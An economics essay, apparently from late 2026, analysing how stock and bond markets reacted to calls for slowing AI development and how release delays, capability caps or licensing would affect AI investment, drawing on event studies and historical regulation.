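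A researcher first uses past prices to estimate how closely the share usually follows the market:

$$\text{expected return} = \alpha + \beta \times \text{market return}$$

Here *α* is the share's usual daily drift, which is close to zero, and *β* is how much the share tends to move when the market moves by 1%. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected return, and the researcher attributes it to the news.

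On Monday, 14 September 2026, the first trading day after Amodei's call for slower development, the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip companies, fell 5.9%. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 0.48%, according to The Standard's *Wall Street ends down, calls for AI slowdown pummel chipmakers* (2026), which reports both figures. Assuming chip shares typically move 1.8 times as much as the market, they would have been expected to fall by about 0.9%, leaving an abnormal return of about −5%.

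This figure measures the effect of Amodei's call only if investors did not expect it, since otherwise they would have traded on it earlier. It must also be true that nothing else hit chip shares unusually hard in the same period and that the call did not move the benchmark much.

None of these conditions held perfectly. Concern about AI had grown since Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning the week before, according to Reuters' *Nasdaq drags on Wall St as AI slowdown fears hammer Nvidia, chipmakers* (2026). Amodei made his call on a Saturday, so Monday's prices also reflected the weekend's other news, including Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026, reported in Mint's *US market crash*. Nvidia and other AI companies also make up a large part of the S&P 500, so the benchmark itself included some of the reaction.

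Even a perfect estimate would not show how much a slowdown would cost chipmakers, because investors did not know whether one would happen. Roughly,

$$\text{abnormal return} \approx \text{change in probability} \times \text{loss if it happens}$$

A 5% fall could mean investors thought a slowdown had become 10 percentage points more likely and would halve the value of chipmakers. It could equally mean they thought a slowdown had become 50 points more likely and would reduce that value by 10%. The first seems more plausible to me, since no developer had announced a halt and President Trump rejected the idea of slowing down that same day. If so, investors expected an actual slowdown to reduce chipmakers' value by much more than Monday's 5%.

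### Chips down, software up

*特朗普抨击Anthropic CEO，称AI发展不能“踩刹车”* (罗, 2026) gives closing prices for a wider range of companies. The table combines them with figures from The Standard, Reuters and Roytburg.

| Shares | Change on 14 September | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Corning, Coherent and Lumentum (optical parts for data centres) | −10% to −13% | Close |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | −5.9% | Close |
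| Nvidia | −3.4% | Close |
| Amazon | −1.6% | Late morning |
| Meta | +1.4% | Late morning |
| Microsoft | +1.6% | Late morning |
| Alphabet | Almost +2% | Late morning |
| ServiceNow, Adobe and Workday (business software) | +4% to +7.4% | Close |
| CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks (cybersecurity) | +13% to +14% | Close |

Investors had other reasons to sell that day. Oil was expensive, inflation was rising, and traders put the chance of an interest-rate rise that week at about 90%. The yield on ten-year US government bonds briefly passed 5% for the first time since 2023. Higher rates especially reduce the value of companies whose profits are far in the future. A profit of $100 in ten years is worth about $42 today at a discount rate of 9% but $39 at 10%, a fall of almost 9%. The same change reduces the value of a profit due next year by less than 1%.

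But rates and oil do not explain the pattern in the table well. Software companies also depend on distant profits, yet their shares rose. Reuters notes that fear of disruption by AI had been holding these shares down, so investors may have expected a slowdown to protect them. The gain in Brent crude oil also shrank from about 4% in the morning to 1% at the close, but chip shares barely recovered.

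The rise in cybersecurity shares probably had a different cause. Amodei had warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet within six to 12 months, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/Aktien New York Schluss* (2026) for 14 September. Customers who believed him would buy more protection whether or not development slowed.

### Less spending, or a change of leader?

The split between chipmakers and their customers could reflect Luria's argument, in Roytburg's article, that cloud companies could rely on existing capacity, or Ives's argument, in the same article, that other developers could catch up.

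The fall in chip shares fits Luria's explanation better. Developers that are catching up need chips too, so a change of leader alone should not hurt Nvidia much. Shares in the optical companies, which depend heavily on new construction, fell furthest. Erik Kratz of Arena Private Wealth also thought investors were selling chipmakers' shares because those companies were the most exposed to slower improvement in models, according to Reuters' *Analysis-Investors nervous about AI spending slowdown after industry warnings* (2026).

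Amazon fits Luria's explanation poorly. It had the largest construction budget of the four and so the most to save, but it was the only one whose shares fell. Ives's explanation might account for this, because Amazon owns part of Anthropic and relies on it more than Alphabet does. Alphabet also owns a stake but has leading models of its own. Meta's rise fits both explanations, because Meta could spend less and was also behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft is harder to classify, because it builds its own models but also owns part of OpenAI.

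Anthropic and OpenAI were private companies in September, so they had no daily share prices to show how much investors thought a slowdown would cost the leaders. Those prices would have been the most direct test of Ives's argument.

### The following week

Chip shares began to recover on Tuesday, even though pressure from interest rates and oil prices increased. The ten-year yield reached 5.04%, its highest since 2007, and American crude oil rose by more than 4%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks fall as Fed begins policy meeting* (2026). The S&P 500 fell again, but Nvidia gained 0.6%, and Qualcomm, AMD and Marvell gained between 1.3% and 4.3% (awp, *Aktien New York Schluss*, 2026). This makes it less likely that rates and oil caused Monday's fall in chip shares.

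Analysts gave reasons not to worry. Vivek Arya of Bank of America saw no sign of slowing in chip orders, long-term agreements or prices, and raised his estimate of the 2030 chip market from $2.7 trillion to $3.2 trillion. Citigroup's analysts argued that developers think safety work takes a lot of computing, so more caution might increase demand for chips, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/Aktien New York Schluss* (2026) for 16 September. Timothy Arcuri of UBS didn't expect a large slowdown either, but he called the debate a substantial new risk and thought chip companies could meet investors' expectations only if construction went very well.

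The Federal Reserve raised interest rates on Wednesday, and chip shares rose the same day. Nvidia was then about 2% below its price before Amodei's call. On Thursday, semiconductor companies were among the strongest performers as oil prices and bond yields fell, according to WAM's *US stocks close higher, boosted by tech gains* (2026).

By 21 September the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite had reached a record close about 3% above its level before the call. The chip index gained 4.3% that day. Reuters' *Nasdaq notches record-high close, AI optimism reignites and Treasury yields retreat* (2026) reports that investors saw signs that AI spending was still growing. But oil and bond yields had also fallen, so the recovery does not prove that investors had stopped worrying about a slowdown.

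Investors' renewed confidence also doesn't show how they would react to a real slowdown. Chuck Carlson of Horizon Investment Services told Reuters that he wanted to see cancelled orders or construction deals before he treated the slowdown as more than talk. If most investors thought like him, their confidence returned because they expected no slowdown, not because they thought one would be harmless.

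### Why DeepSeek hit the same shares

Chip shares had fallen much further in January 2025, for almost the opposite reason. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones while apparently needing far less computing. Investors sold chip shares even though progress had been cheaper than they expected, and Nvidia lost about 17% of its value on 27 January, five times its fall on 14 September 2026.

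Both reactions make sense if we divide demand for chips into two parts:

$$\text{computing needed} = \text{amount of AI work} \times \text{computing per unit of work}$$

If investors expect the amount of work to grow tenfold and the computing needed per unit of work to halve, they expect demand for computing to grow fivefold. Demand would grow only threefold if slower progress limited the growth in work to sixfold, or if work still grew tenfold but a more efficient method cut the computing per unit by 70% instead of half.

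A cheaper method lets developers lower their prices, so customers may buy more. If work grew 17-fold instead of tenfold, demand for computing would return to about five times its original level. A slowdown would not automatically restore demand in this way, although safety research or cheaper models could restore some of it.

Reuters describes the DeepSeek sell-off as short-lived, and large technology companies did not cut their spending. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on capex in 2025 and planned to spend roughly twice that in 2026. Models also became much more capable during those two years, so the increase does not prove that cheaper AI raised demand for chips. A fall in chip shares is a poor measure of how much investors value AI progress, since the same shares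 fell both on news of cheaper progress and on talk of slower progress.

### The autumn sell-off

Chip shares fell further in October than in September. The semiconductor index lost about 15.7% in eight trading days, its longest run of losses since October 2008, according to The Straits Times' *Nasdaq climbs as US chip and AI-linked stocks bounce back*. Investors worried that higher interest rates would make AI construction harder to finance. After a partial recovery, the Nasdaq was still up 13.9% for the year on 27 October, according to the Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday 10/27/2026* (2026). The Nasdaq 100, which tracks large technology companies, then fell 3.5% on 30 October, after Alphabet and Amazon published their results.

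By late November, investors had at least four worries, which Singh, The Straits Times and Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* describe between them.

| Worry | Example | Would faster progress in AI help? |
|---|---|---|
| Returns on spending | Alphabet fell 13% in a day after weak search revenue and a second quarter of negative free cash flow | Yes, if better models brought in more revenue |
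| Debt | CoreWeave fell more than 25% in a week over its $50 billion of debt | Perhaps, if better models filled its data centres |
| Data-centre politics | The Democrats won the midterm elections, which raised the prospect of tougher regulation and more obstacles to construction | No |
| Nvidia's leadership | Nvidia fell 6% on 24 November as a rally over the rehiring of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, faded | No |

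None of the three explanations for the sell-off is slower progress in AI models. Tougher regulation comes closest, but a state that blocks a data centre limits computing capacity even if models keep improving.

Share prices also moved differently than in September. On 25 November, Oracle, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft fell between 1.4% and 4.3% before the market opened, alongside the chipmakers. If investors had only expected these companies to build less, they would have had some reason to buy their shares, as they seemed to on 14 September. The joint fall fits better with doubts about whether the companies will recover what they have already spent or promised to spend.

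Suppliers lost value even when their business was improving. Dell raised its annual revenue and profit forecasts for the third time that year, and its shares fell 7.2%. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which also makes AI servers, raised its revenue forecast, and its shares fell 16.3%. Strong sales by these companies mean higher costs for the builders, so strong demand for equipment did not show whether the builders would earn a return on their spending.

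Prices in the credit market separate debt from other worries more clearly, because lenders care mainly about whether a company can pay. A credit default swap is insurance against a borrower's default, and its price is an annual percentage of the insured debt. Singh reports prices of 1.754% for Broadcom and about 0.84% for Alphabet at the end of October. If lenders expected to recover 40% of their money after a default, Broadcom's price would imply a default risk of about 2.9% a year:

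$$\frac{1.754\%}{1 - 0.40} \approx 2.9\%$$

The real expectation is probably lower, since sellers of insurance also want a profit. CoreWeave was in much more trouble. The yield on its bonds due in 2031 rose to almost 18% on 25 November, so lenders evidently saw a serious risk of default. A company borrowing at that rate would struggle to build new data centres however good the models were.

### Anthropic's first week on the market

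Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, in the middle of the sell-off, at an offer price of $83. Judging by the percentage changes in Reuters, they opened at about $112 and closed at about $97, a gain of about 17% on the offer price. They traded at $87.28 the next day and were well below $83 by 25 November, when investors who had bought at the opening price had lost more than a quarter of their money.

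Part of the fall had little to do with Anthropic. On the day its shares dropped 10%, Nvidia fell about 6% and AMD more than 8%. Robert Pavlik of Dakota Wealth told Reuters that he thought investors were sceptical of the market rather than the company. An event study could compare Anthropic with other AI shares to remove some of the effect of the wider fall, but researchers would have no earlier prices to estimate its *β*.

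Some of the early trading was also a poor guide to Anthropic's expected profits. Morgan Stanley, the bank responsible for stabilising the price, closed the position it was using to do so. The research firm Intropic said that index funds, which have to buy a share when it joins their index, might buy up to 30% of Anthropic's shares by the end of the year. Anthropic had raised $93.5 billion after the banks used their option to buy extra shares, but it had sold only about 8% of its existing stock, so trading in a small part of the company set the price for all of it.

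Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook thought the price already reflected an expectation among investors that most of Anthropic's growth plan would succeed. In that case, a good new model would raise the price only if it exceeded investors' expectations, while an ordinary disappointment could lower it considerably.

Now that Anthropic is listed, researchers can more directly study a delay by a single developer, such as the six-week training delay announced on 30 November. They would still need to separate the cost of the delay from the effect of anything investors inferred about the company's security or the dangers of its next model.

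### AI releases and interest rates

A single event can coincide with other news, so economists prefer to average over many. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studies US government bonds around 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models, from November 2022 to December 2025. It uses bonds because a share price can change either when investors expect different profits or when they value future money differently. A government bond makes fixed payments, so changes in its price mostly reflect how investors value future money.

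The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish explain why AI should matter here. People who expect to be much richer in future have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer higher interest. People who think AI may kill them also have less reason to save. A simplified version of the theory is

$$r \approx \rho + \delta + \gamma g - \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma^2\sigma^2$$

where *r* is the interest rate after inflation and *ρ* is people's impatience. The annual chance of an outcome that makes savings worthless is *δ*, which covers both extinction and unlimited abundance. Expected growth in consumption is *g*, and *σ* is the uncertainty about it. Finally, *γ* measures how much people dislike an uneven or risky standard of living. If *γ* is 2, one percentage point of extra expected growth raises the interest rate by two points.

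Chow and his co-authors compared countries and found higher real interest rates where people expected faster growth. Andrews and Farboodi point out that earlier researchers who used shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation often found a weak or even negative relationship. The level of interest rates alone is a poor indicator of AI expectations. In September 2026, ten-year yields were at their highest in almost two decades, but The Standard attributed the rise to inflation, heavy borrowing and concern about US government finances.

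Andrews and Farboodi instead look at how yields changed around model releases. Yields fell, which is the opposite of what a simple growth story predicts. They fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls began before the releases, perhaps because outside experts already had access to some of the models.

Andrews and Farboodi tested whether chance could explain this by comparing the real release dates with randomly chosen dates in the same years. They also dropped up to three releases at a time and compared the results with those for central-bank meetings, technology conferences and government bond auctions. The falls remained and were often still statistically significant. They were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

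In their model, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the annual chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points. The second figure is twice the first because they set *γ* at 2. Good news about AI would not normally make people expect slower growth, so other economists have looked for different explanations. One is that the gains might go mostly to rich households, who save much of their income and would bid up the price of safe bonds.

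Kung and Paron argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth makes government debt safer because tax revenue rises much more than spending. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would lower yields by about 0.7 points, so the 0.09-point fall they cite over fifteen days would require only about 0.013 points of extra growth. They admit that Congress could undo the effect by cutting taxes, as it did after the surpluses of the late 1990s.

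The main objection is that the result depends on which releases are counted. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) examines 47 releases, 23 of them open-weight. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around closed releases and rose by about as much around open ones, so the average over all releases was close to zero. Björkegren finds no meaningful difference between strong and weak models, or between those near and further behind the frontier. Explanations based on capability alone, including Kung and Paron's, do not easily explain these findings, since an open-weight model should also help growth and tax revenue. Investors may care more about who profits from AI, or the release dates may have coincided with other news.

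Björkegren also notes that the original results add up to an implausibly large effect. Together, the 2023 and 2024 releases would have lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points, from an average of about 4.25%. Investors would have had to be surprised in the same direction repeatedly, even though they could have learned from the earlier releases.

Wachter and Wachter avoid the problem of release dates by using investment instead. They argue that the largest technology companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in line with their capital spending, and calculate how large a productivity boom would justify the spending planned through 2027. According to Andrews and Farboodi, the result implies high expected economic growth with a great deal of uncertainty. But a company may also build data centres because it fears losing customers to rivals that are building them, in which case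 its spending would overstate the growth its managers expect.

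## What would a limit on every developer do to AI investment?

A company that builds data centres mainly to keep up with its rivals could build fewer if a rule slowed all of them at once. AI developers began asking for such a rule in the summer of 2026. At the time, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), none of them could risk slowing down alone.

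On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The letter was a non-binding request for the American government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, points out that the signatories were asking to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one.

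In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) went further. He wanted outside evaluators inside every leading company, then common standards and limits on unchecked progress among developers in democratic countries, and eventually coordination with authoritarian governments. He wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and OpenAI promised to match that commitment.

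The heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, work with an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for fixing problems. The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it establishes no common auditor or testing method. A company could keep all four promises and still train the largest model it can afford and release it whenever it likes, so the accord should have almost no direct effect on investment.

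Amodei and OpenAI made firmer proposals on 30 November. Amodei outlined a law that would let regulators block frontier companies from releasing, training or internally using a model that posed an unacceptable risk, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Hours later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. OpenAI's proposal relies on standards agreed between companies and gives government no specific role.

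None of this was law at the start of December. A Democratic majority in the new Congress may make an AI law more likely, but Trump can still veto it, as Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* points out, and Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override him. The White House's proposal would create no new regulator and would override state AI laws, according to a machine-written summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Amodei wants states to remain free to set stricter rules. Data centres are partly a separate matter because states, counties and utilities decide most permits and grid connections. For investors, the midterms probably widened the range of possible rules.

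### Delay, cap or licence

The table shows the likely effects of three designs if all leading developers comply.

| Design | Expected revenue | Training spending | Inference demand | Chip orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay before release | Arrives later, then grows as before | Little change | Arrives later | Dip once, then recover |
| Capability cap | Depends on new uses for existing abilities | Falls when the cap binds | Rises if lower prices attract enough use | Fall before the cap binds |
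| Licence after safety tests | Moves to developers that pass | Shifts towards safety work and retraining | Little change if several pass | Become harder to predict |

If every developer waits three months before each release, each model still sells for as long as it would have, because rivals' models are late too. The industry's revenue arrives three months later. If revenue would have grown by 50% a year, it still grows at that rate, but at any given date it is about 10% lower than it would have been. The loss is smaller if some of that growth would have come from existing models.

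Chip orders fall by more at first because they depend on how much capacity the industry needs to add. Suppose the industry has 100 units of computing and would need 150 a year later without the delay. With the delay it needs about 136, so it adds about 36 units instead of 50, or 29% fewer. The year after, it adds only 10% fewer than it would have without the delay.

Amodei's proposed waiting period would instead bar a developer, for 60 to 90 days, from using a much more capable new model to advance its next frontier models, except for safety work. Suppose the next model takes 180 days to develop with the newest model's help and 240 days with only the previous model's. During a 75-day wait, researchers would do 31% of the work, and they would finish the rest in 124 days, so the wait would add only 19 days. But if the newest model could cut development to 60 days, the same wait would nearly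 double the total, to 116 days. The rule would therefore be most costly for investors who expect AI to speed up its own development. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which would add less than four days in the first case.

Under a capability cap, developers could keep improving efficiency and finding customers, as in the earlier example of frozen capability. But a cap can reduce chip orders well before any model reaches it. Suppose a training data centre opens in 2028, lasts five years and would earn 100 a year from training without a cap. If a cap binds from 2029 and the owner can then earn only 60 a year from inference, average annual income over the five years falls to 68. A lender who expects this will offer less money when construction starts.

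The effect on investment depends largely on how officials measure capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). A perplexity of four means that the model is about as uncertain as somebody choosing between four equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Developers would not cross the limit until they could monitor AI behaviour well enough. A limit on perplexity alone would restrict pre-training more than reinforcement learning, which can improve a model's use of tools without improving its predictions of ordinary text. Developers might then move computing from pre-training to reinforcement learning and keep ordering chips. OpenAI wants to combine perplexity with other tests, which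 could restrict reinforcement learning too.

A cap can also rise on a schedule. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that developers could agree to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year. Investors could plan around such a rate more easily than around a fixed ceiling with no known end date.

Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework proposed something close to a licence, under which developers would test their models for catastrophic risks, publish the results and answer to an agency with authority to act on them (Anthropic, 2026). Under a licence, developers do not know how long they will have to wait to release a model. If each round of tests takes two months and a model has an even chance of passing each round, the average wait is four months, but one model in eight fails three times and waits at least eight months. The rule is the same for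 every developer, but one that fails while its rivals pass is in effect under a unilateral limit. That is a serious risk for a neocloud with one large tenant, but a minor one for a cloud company with several developers as customers.

### Why unclear rules can deter more than strict ones

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck explain in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) why a company may postpone a project that looks profitable. If the company cannot recover the money once it is spent, and will soon learn something important about the project's prospects, waiting lets it avoid a bad investment.

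Suppose a data centre costs 100. It will be worth 160 if the government adopts light rules and 60 if it adopts strict ones. The two outcomes are equally likely, and the builder will learn which rules apply in a year. The builder discounts future money at 10%.

$$\text{build now: } 0.5 \times 160 + 0.5 \times 60 - 100 = 10$$

$$\text{wait a year: } \frac{0.5 \times (160-100)}{1.1} \approx 27$$

Building now would make a profit on average, but the company does better to wait. Suppose the government instead immediately announces a fairly strict rule that makes the data centre worth 105. That is less than the average of 110 under uncertainty, but the company no longer gains anything by waiting, so it builds. A rule that made the data centre worth 60 would stop construction, however clearly the government announced it.

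Competition weakens the case for waiting. If waiting a year would lose the company so many customers to rivals that the good outcome was worth only 120, waiting would be worth about 9 and the company would build now. This helps explain why the large builders raised their spending in 2026 despite talk of a slowdown. Neoclouds and lenders with fewer customers to lose have more reason to wait.

American policy in 2026 was unclear in this way. Besides suspending Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, according to Fortune (2026). Officials had decided that the model's abilities resembled those that led to the earlier suspension. An investor would have struggled to predict either decision. Investors therefore faced regulatory risk even without a general AI law.

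### Do safety rules make AI easier to finance?

Supporters of safety rules argue that investors would gain from them too, since a serious accident could provoke a far harsher response. Suppose a lender sees a 5% chance each year that an accident leads the government to shut down much of the business, and believes good rules would cut this to 1%. Over a five-year loan, the rules would reduce the chance of a shutdown from about 23% to 5%. If lenders recover 40% of their money after a default, they need roughly 3% extra interest a year to cover the risk without the rules, and 0.6% with them. On $50 billion of debt, the difference saves the borrower about $1.2 billion a year.

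Nuclear power shows that a shutdown can last a long time. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American utilities faced new safety requirements for reactors they were still building, and they cancelled dozens of projects. But cancellations had begun before the accident, and high interest rates and weak demand for electricity also contributed.

Rules can create a similar risk. If an official could withdraw a licence without warning or a right of appeal, lenders would want extra interest for that too. The financing argument holds only if the rules remove more uncertainty than they add. That seems more likely with a fixed delay or published tests than with a general power to block unacceptable risks.

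Anthropic's shareholders did not seem alarmed by the prospect of regulation. Ortutay reports that its shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, when Amodei announced the training delay and called for a law. One day's movement in a newly listed share is weak evidence, but it is hard to reconcile with a widespread fear that regulation would ruin the company.

The Citigroup analysts are partly right that more caution might increase demand for chips. Developers have to run models to test them, and they may run a second model to monitor the first. If the second model needs a tenth as much computing as the first, it would raise inference demand by 10% for as long as customers use the first.

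However, safety work would have to grow several times over to replace the training that a strict cap would stop. Suppose a developer uses 30 units of computing power for customers, 60 for making models more capable and 10 for safety. If a cap halves the capability work, it frees 30 units, and safety work would have to quadruple to use them. Anthropic's six-week delay does not yet show whether safety work would grow that much. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that smaller-scale research is continuing alongside the safety work.

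### When is slower adoption worth its cost?

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study the value of learning in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). In their model, a new technology improves faster than the old one but may cause a disaster, and industries that have adopted it may be unable to switch back. The best policy in the model is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later, as time without a disaster makes people more confident that it is safe.

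When a technology improves faster, it can be better to adopt it more slowly if a disaster would do large damage that grows with the technology's productivity. Most of the benefits of a fast-improving technology lie in the future, so society loses little by first finding out whether it is safe. Companies left to themselves adopt too quickly because they do not pay for all the damage. A single rule for every industry helps but does not generally give the best result, since a mistake in one industry may do much more harm than in another.

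This supports restrictions on risky uses more directly than it supports a cap on training. Acemoglu and Lensman take the technology's rate of improvement as given, so their model cannot be used to estimate how much a limit would reduce investment in better models.

Charles Jones considers a harsher choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In his simplest example, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% annual chance of killing everyone. Society can use AI for as long as it likes and then stop. The best time to stop is when

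$$v(c) = \frac{g}{\delta}$$

Here *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, *g* is the growth that AI brings, and *δ* is the annual risk. The right-hand side is 10. Jones starts with *v*(*c*) at about 6. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them relative to staying alive, so *v*(*c*) rises until it reaches 10.

How soon that happens depends on *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

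| *γ* | Years of AI use | Total risk of extinction | Consumption when AI stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 33% | 55 times the starting level |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4% | 1.6 times |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2% | 1.3 times |

A small change in one assumption turns a 40-year AI boom into a brief one, so it would be unwise to base a policy on any single row. Jones also finds that society should accept much more risk if AI cures diseases, because it is then risking lives to save lives rather than to increase consumption. His simplest example leaves out safety research that makes AI less dangerous during a delay, and Amodei expects that research to be the main benefit of pacing. If waiting reduces the risk, society has a reason to slow down now and use AI for longer.

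### What happened when drugs needed a licence

American drug regulation changed from something like a fixed delay to a licensing system. A 1938 law required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but allowed them to start selling it after 60 days unless officials objected or extended the review. In 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad, Congress required companies to prove that drugs worked and to wait for explicit approval.

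The economist Sam Peltzman compared the two periods in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). The number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year before the change to about 16 afterwards. He used the past relationship between new drugs and market size to estimate how many would have appeared under the old law, and attributed almost all of the fall to the new law. He concluded that patients lost more from having fewer new drugs and weaker price competition than they gained from avoiding useless drugs, and that the net loss was equivalent to a tax of 5% to 10% on all drug purchases.

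Later researchers doubted that the law caused all of the decline. The number of new drugs had started falling before 1962, and companies may have already made many of the easier discoveries. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which had milder rules. They found that new drugs per research dollar fell about sixfold in America during the 1960s but also about threefold in Britain. If the American decline would have matched Britain's without the law, the law still accounts for a further halving. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist, argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that officials were already demanding evidence of effectiveness before 1962, which makes a simple before-and-after comparison misleading. He also stresses that doctors and patients rely on the regulator's reputation when deciding whether to trust a new drug.

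The number of new drugs is also an incomplete measure of investment, because American drug companies kept raising their research budgets after 1962 while producing fewer new drugs. An AI licence could have the same effect, with developers spending more on each model and releasing fewer. Chipmakers would do fairly well in that case, and better than customers would.

But a drug company that passes its trials usually has a patent, which keeps copies off the market for years. An AI developer has no such protection, so if it spent a year on tests and an open-weight model matched its product four months after release, it might not recover the cost. A strict AI licence could therefore discourage investment more than drug approval did, unless every competing model had to pass the same tests.

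### What could undo a common limit

Developers in China might not accept an American limit. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Delaying every American release by three months would shorten that lead by three months in total, because the delays would not accumulate. A cap would eliminate the lead within a year if Chinese developers kept their pace, and after that they could move ahead. Customers outside the United States could then shift their spending to Chinese companies.

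Agreement with China looked difficult in September. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* calling Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve American hegemony. The US and China have since agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but it does not limit what either country trains.

Amodei would instead combine domestic limits with tighter controls on chip exports and on Chinese access to data centres abroad. These controls also cost investors money. Diario TI reports that new American rules on remote access to chips had already led Nvidia to suspend shipments to South-East Asia. Chipmakers could lose sales both to a domestic limit and to the controls meant to protect it.

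Open-weight models are difficult to limit because nobody can recall a copy that people have already downloaded. Amodei's proposed law would also exempt smaller companies. This would spare start-ups the cost of testing but let them keep improving open-weight models until they cross the law's threshold. Under a cap on the leading developers, those models could catch up and drive prices down. Regulators could lower the threshold as smaller companies improved, though each change would add to investors' uncertainty.

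A limit on releases would also leave companies free to use stronger models in secret. Elon Musk raised this possibility in response to Amodei's September essay. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public. In that case, training spending and chip orders would not fall, but customers would see little progress. Developers would have less revenue to cover these costs, so they would need more money from investors.

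Outside evaluators are supposed to prevent secret use. Since mid-October, six researchers from the evaluation group METR have had employee-like access to new Claude models, Punto Informatico reports. METR concluded that Anthropic's pace of progress had almost doubled within a year, but Diario TI notes that the company did not publish much of the evidence, for commercial reasons. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks developers are not providing the full access they promised, because they want to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that audits will matter unless somebody can act on a bad result.

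Competition law is a different kind of obstacle. The Sherman Act forbids American companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially suspicious of agreements to limit output. Good intentions are a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court ruled that the society could not justify the ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

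If OpenAI and Anthropic privately agreed to release nothing before March, they would seriously risk breaking this law. Suspicion would be reasonable, since both companies in the earlier payoff table earn more when both hold back. They could more safely publish a common test and each decide alone how to act on the results. They may also lobby together for a law. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support, but he also wants companies to agree on standards while Congress deliberates, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Any agreement that went beyond testing and set common release dates or capability limits would need an exemption from Congress, or at least official guidance that gave the companies some confidence.

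### Can an industry become too big to slow down?

The more money that depends on AI, the more a government has to lose by restricting it. If a strict cap halved the largest builders' annual capital spending of about $970 billion, and half of the lost spending would have gone to imported equipment, American suppliers and construction companies would lose up to $240 billion of sales a year.

A fall in share prices would add to the damage because people spend less when their savings shrink. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Plamen Nenov and Alp Simsek estimated in 2021 that American households cut their annual spending by about 3.2 cents for each dollar of stock-market wealth they lose. If AI companies lost $4 trillion of value and American households bore the whole loss, consumer spending would fall by about $130 billion a year.

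Losses on debt could spread further than losses to shareholders, because a lender that loses money may cut its lending to companies that have nothing to do with AI. Off-balance-sheet commitments make this risk harder for officials to judge, because the same data centre may appear as a lease for one company, a loan for another and a guarantee for a third. A finance ministry unsure who would bear the losses might oppose a cap even if the losses were manageable.

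Companies may expect this reluctance and invest more because of it. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described a similar problem in 1977. A government may prefer that nobody build on a flood plain, but once houses are there, it will want to build dams to protect them. People who foresee this will build there. Similarly, a data-centre builder that expects officials to avoid a costly limit has less reason to prepare for one, and each new data centre makes the limit costlier.

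There is little evidence that financial exposure decided American policy in 2026. Trump opposed a slowdown mainly because he saw it as a threat to American leadership, and Alberto quotes him saying "whoever wins AI wins". Officials also suspended Anthropic's best models for several weeks and delayed OpenAI's. But both measures were temporary, and a long cap on every developer would put far more debt at risk.

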